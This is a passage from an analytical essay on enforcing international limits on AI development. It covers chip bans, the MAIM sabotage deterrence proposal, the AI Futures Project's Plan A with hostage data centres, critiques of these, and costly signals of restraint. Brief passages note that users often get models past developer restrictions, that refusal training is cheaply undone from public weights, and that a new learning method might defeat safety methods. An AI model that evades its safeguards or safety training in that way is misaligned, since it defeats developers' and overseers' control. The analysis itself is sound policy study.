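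Taiwan's position would be especially difficult. The draft treaty's commentary suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. But under the draft's rules on chipmaking equipment, TSMC could not buy new machines for making AI chips without the Executive Council's approval, which would give Beijing a veto over the island's most important industry. Taiwan would probably want a guarantee against such a veto before it agreed to help enforce controls on the world's chips. The Netherlands would have a similar but milder problem, since ASML would need American and Chinese consent to sell those machines to any other member.

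### What a chip ban can't take back

A trade ban also does nothing about models that are already public. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can run the model on their own chips. The draft treaty's commentary estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. According to the commentary, nobody can stop people from using these models, so the treaty tries to prevent large improvements by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP.

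That limit would be hard to enforce against small groups. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay outside monitoring, would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, so a patient team could exceed the limit without owning enough chips to be monitored. O would not be bound by the limit, and could combine published models with any chips it made, smuggled or bought before the ban.

The draft therefore works best if governments stop before anyone publishes a model that is dangerous to run. In August 2025 the draft said existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research substantially. METR's recent findings at Anthropic suggest that newer models can. If O obtained the weights of such a model, a chip ban would limit how many copies O could run, but O would no longer need to train one itself.

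## Can the threat of sabotage take the place of law enforcement?

A government that can't arrest the people running a foreign AI project or cut off its chip supply could still threaten to sabotage it. Two proposals rely on that threat. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025, rivals would disable any project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would each build their newest data centres where the other could destroy them.

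With either threat, A could punish B without relying on police or courts in B. But someone would still have to decide whether B had gone too far, and A would have to be willing to carry out the threat even though doing so would badly harm A.

### A standoff without a treaty

Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that states are already approaching something like nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In their view, no state would dare to seek an AI monopoly, because its rivals could respond with anything from covert interference to physical damage.

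MAIM needs no agreement, so A could use it against O, the non-party, as well as against B. A's leaders would have to detect that a project was heading for dominance, and they alone would judge the evidence. They might disrupt one training run or destroy a whole site. B would believe the threat if A seemed to fear B's dominance more than B's retaliation.

In a simple version, A attacks if

q × s × L > E,

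where q is the probability that the project would make B dominant, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is A's loss if B became dominant, and E is the expected cost of retaliation. Suppose L is 100, E is 25 and an attack has an even chance of working. A attacks only if it thinks dominance is more than 50% likely. Early in the project A's leaders might put that probability at 10%, and B would have little to fear. The threat becomes believable as the project nears success, when A may have little time left to act.

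Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other in advance how their responses would escalate, so that B didn't mistake a limited act for the start of a war. They would also build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid attacking in error. Because this access could also help A plan an attack, it involves the transparency-security trade-off.

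### Why AI gives no clear warning

A missile launch is a single event that satellites can detect within minutes, and it has few innocent explanations. Progress towards a dominant AI is gradual, happens largely in software, and is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial work.

Suppose 2% of large foreign projects are bids for dominance, and A's intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 80% of those bids and 10% of the other projects. Only 14% of the alarms would be correct, so if A attacked after every alarm, about six in seven attacks would hit ordinary projects.

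With a limited first response, such mistakes would do less harm. But a covert response may not work as a warning, because B may take it for a technical fault and carry on. An attack may also only delay a project, and B could hide the next one better. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants did great damage but left inspectors unable to account for the country's uranium.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a government is to launch a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. MAIM is more convincing as a warning that a race could lead to war than as a reliable way to enforce limits on AI.

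### How Plan A would work

Plan A tries to create by agreement the visibility and vulnerability that MAIM assumes. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released the plan on July 9, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

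The main steps, as *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describe them, are:

1. Both countries declare their AI chips, open their data centres to inspection and pause new training.
2. Training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and training methods, but not the weights of frontier models.
3. The two governments raise a ceiling on AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts.
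4. AI systems at that level help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, before anyone builds something more powerful.

The world keeps building data centres during the deal, so a race that broke out in 2035 would be much faster than one in 2030. Plan A proposes to address this through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which America would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country would move to seize the other's sites, and the owners would presumably destroy their chips rather than lose them.

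Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also suggests chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July, he says either method might be enough but recommends both, because governments may suspect that someone could tamper with a technical switch.

Each country would keep about as much computing power in storage as it had before the deal. Destroying the rest would return both countries to roughly their old position, without the extra chips that made defection attractive.

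A government would learn of a violation from research logs that companies published as they worked. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits, because a company could comply only until the auditors left. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and either the United States or China could decide to destroy the other's new data centres. On this account, the threat is believable because a government would accept enormous economic damage to prevent something it feared more.

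### How likely do its supporters think it is to work?

Plan A's supporters don't claim that the deal would be safe or permanent. The next table gives their main estimates. The two estimates for the period to 2040 come from a reply in the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. According to the reply, the first comes from "our current best-guess modeling".

| Question | Estimate | Where it appears |
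|---|---|---|
| Will governments adopt something like Plan A? | 3–15%, or 5–20% | Friedman gives the first range, 80,000 Hours the second |
| What share of existing AI chips could investigators trace? | 98.5% | *Introducing Plan A* |
| Would a covert project reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040? | About 10% | Reply to Mowshowitz |
| Would the deal dissolve or badly degrade by then? | About 50% | Reply to Mowshowitz |
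| Would there be a total catastrophe even under Plan A? | About 15% | 80,000 Hours |

Friedman reports a similar figure from the project's analysis, a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year at a constant rate. The estimates for covert projects are less settled. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

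On these figures, the deal is about five times as likely to break down as a covert project is to succeed. The threat of destruction therefore matters most when everyone can see that the deal is failing.

A 10% chance of success might still tempt B to cheat. Suppose success is worth 100 to B, the project costs 2, and A has an even chance of catching it. Without a penalty, cheating is worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 on average, so the penalty for being caught must exceed 16 to deter B.

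A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China might join the deal and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America even if its covert project failed. But China would also get that benefit by complying, and could lose it if caught cheating. The objection is stronger if China expects the deal to collapse soon regardless.

### Would either side carry out the threat?

Tom Davidson doubts that the threat of sabotage can replace law enforcement. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), he compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piled up in a city threatened by fire. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have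 taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

A would therefore have to detect a violation and respond within days or even hours. Davidson worries that the defector could prepare to defend its data centres, or copy its best models elsewhere before losing them. He suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own sites abroad.

His biggest worry is that A would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects its rival to hit back. Under Plan A, the country enforcing the deal is the one that destroys data centres. It too would expect its rival to hit back, so fear of retaliation could protect the defector.

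Davidson points out that the rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the defector from quickly rebuilding. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036, and the government supports people with a dividend tied to computing power. An American president who enforced the deal could expect voters to lose much of the income they lived on.

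China would have another reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. But China would have only 8% of the stored chips that would survive, and the United States 80%. If China carried out the threat, its computing power would fall from 57% of America's to 10%.

Kokotajlo accepts that the costs are huge, and told 80,000 Hours that this is deliberate. If destruction were cheap, governments might threaten it over a tariff. He wants governments to use it only as a last resort, against something they fear more than the economic loss.

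That reply works well for trade disputes but less well for a war over Taiwan, which he lists among the events that could end the deal, because a government at war may already have accepted terrible losses. The size of A's own losses also limits what the threat can deter. If A would lose 20 from the destruction of its own data centres and 100 from B's success, it will act when it thinks B is more than 20% likely to succeed. If A's economy comes to depend on AI so much that the first loss rises to 60, A will tolerate any risk up to 60%.

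Kokotajlo concedes this. He imagines a future US president who believes superintelligence is now safe and goes ahead, betting that other governments won't destroy the data centres. They are worried, but not frightened enough to do it, so they hope for the best. He still thinks this would be a massive improvement on the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare. He may well be right, but this argument supports the delay rather than the threat of sabotage.

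#### Taking the decision out of human hands

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. B could then no longer count on A's leaders to hesitate, but those leaders would also be unable to stop an attack launched by mistake. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have almost a 10% chance of destroying much of the world economy by accident within a decade.

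Davidson's other idea is to stop building chips and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, the racers would have far less hardware and would need time to build more. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that governments can destroy chips and can't uninvent algorithms. Plentiful chips would also let developers use safer designs that need more computing power. Davidson would start with software because governments could add hardware later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they already had.

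### Who settles a dispute?

Most disputes would be less clear-cut than an open race to superintelligence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. Governments could see what their rivals were doing, but their only other tool would be a threat of mutual destruction.

Kokotajlo's answer in the 80,000 Hours interview is ordinary diplomacy. Suppose a Chinese company develops a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which might also defeat existing safety methods. Because the company's research is public, foreign experts raise the alarm. China's regulator approves the work and the United States objects. It probably wouldn't destroy data centres over this, but it could impose tariffs or tighten export controls. Kokotajlo expects that the more frightening a project is, the less likely it is to go ahead.

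This gives each government some influence without a vote, but it settles disputes by bargaining strength instead of evidence. A government that cared little about tariffs could continue the research. Plan A could borrow the deadlines for explanations and inspections from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Those deadlines would at least stop a dispute from dragging on while the research continued.

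The evidence may also be ambiguous. Kokotajlo's "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something dangerous because they have misjudged it. Transparency should help, since a rival company would have a strong incentive to point out flaws in a safety argument, much as opposing lawyers do in court. He says anyone still too worried about such mistakes should prefer Plan S, a complete shutdown of frontier development. According to the project, even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about ten years and restart the race.

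### Projects too small to target

Neither proposal can deter a project that nobody can find. Alexander writes that a covert project using the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. In the reply to Mowshowitz, such a project has about one-thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the spread of such research. A member of the Plan A team replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy might not preserve the deal, because if both governments knew of the algorithm, each could run it without telling the other.

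Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could do it in months, so the current race would be more dangerous than most people think. The comparison is sound, but it only shows that having no agreement could be worse than having one. If small projects were that powerful, destroying large data centres would no longer protect anyone.

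### Could strikes start a war?

The plan puts the data centres abroad to limit escalation. Kokotajlo says that if China had to fire missiles at sites near Washington, the conflict could easily turn into a world war. Seizing buildings in Mongolia should kill fewer people, and switching off chips by withholding a code would kill nobody. He admits that the plan could still lead to a world war.

Friedman objects that the host countries are sovereign states with their own interests, and that making two rivals vulnerable doesn't necessarily make them stable. Canadians might not want Chinese data centres that the US army was expected to seize. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refused, another country would probably accept in return for money, a share of the data centres or influence over AI. But a host could then threaten the sites itself, so negotiators would have to agree on which countries were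 allowed to destroy which sites.

More AI powers would complicate matters further. Davidson asks where Europe would put its data centres once it caught up. If some were near the United States and others near China, neither country could destroy them all. The United States would have to rely on China to help stop Europe, and might fear that China and Europe would cooperate against it.

### Why is a promise of restraint hard to believe?

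A could instead try to make B less afraid. If B's leaders trusted A not to exploit a lead, they would have less reason to sabotage A's projects or to race. Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do to earn such trust. They define "trampling" as using an overwhelming advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival. They don't assume that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was might still attack first.

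They identify two problems with a promise not to trample:

- **Power shift.** America would make the promise while other countries could still punish it, and would have to keep it after they no longer could. A penalty that looks huge today might also seem trivial if AI made America vastly richer.
- **Type shift.** A president who sincerely made the promise might change after gaining so much power, or lose office to someone with other aims.

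States often support a promise with a costly signal, an action that a dishonest government would find too burdensome to copy. Patell and Guest examine four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could an aggressive state copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | Yes, if trampling is worth more than its reputation |
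| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Yes |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | Maintaining a foreign base | Yes |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held in escrow | Yes, if trampling is worth more than the assets |

The two kinds of sacrifice that a state makes whatever it does later fail to reassure rivals, because an aggressive state has more to gain by seeming harmless. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to America, and an aggressive American government would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 50 to make a reassuring gesture, but an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 150. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one.

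Under an escrow arrangement, America would hand over assets and lose them only if it trampled someone. If the assets were worth 120, even the aggressive government would do better by keeping its promise, but if trampling turned out to be worth 1,000, the deposit would be too small. Someone would also have to hold the assets where a newly dominant America couldn't take them back. Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising signals, but they class it as speculative.

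A pledge backed only by reputation is weaker. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but an overwhelmingly powerful state might not need their cooperation. Regular diplomacy can still help when leaders change, because each new government has to renew the pledge.

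America could go further and build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities or refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers can already write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how they want a model to behave. But users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes a model refuse. A system that seems harmless might also invent something the military could use, or help build a successor without the same limits.

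Modest signals of restraint can be enough when a rival is unsure about the danger. Suppose B attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 5%. It puts the chance that an overwhelming advantage is possible at 30%, the chance that America will get it at 50%, and the chance that America would then abuse it at 40%. Multiplying these gives 6%, so B would attack. If modest signals lowered the last figure from 40% to 30%, the total would fall to 4.5% and B would hold back. The same signals would fail against a government certain of American dominance, because it would still put the chance of being trampled at 30%.

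B would have to check some of these assurances for itself. To be confident that America's AI systems wouldn't help trample it, B would need to know that America had no secret systems that lacked the same limits. Patell and Guest note that this might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States, so America would have to accept much the same inspections it wants from its rivals.
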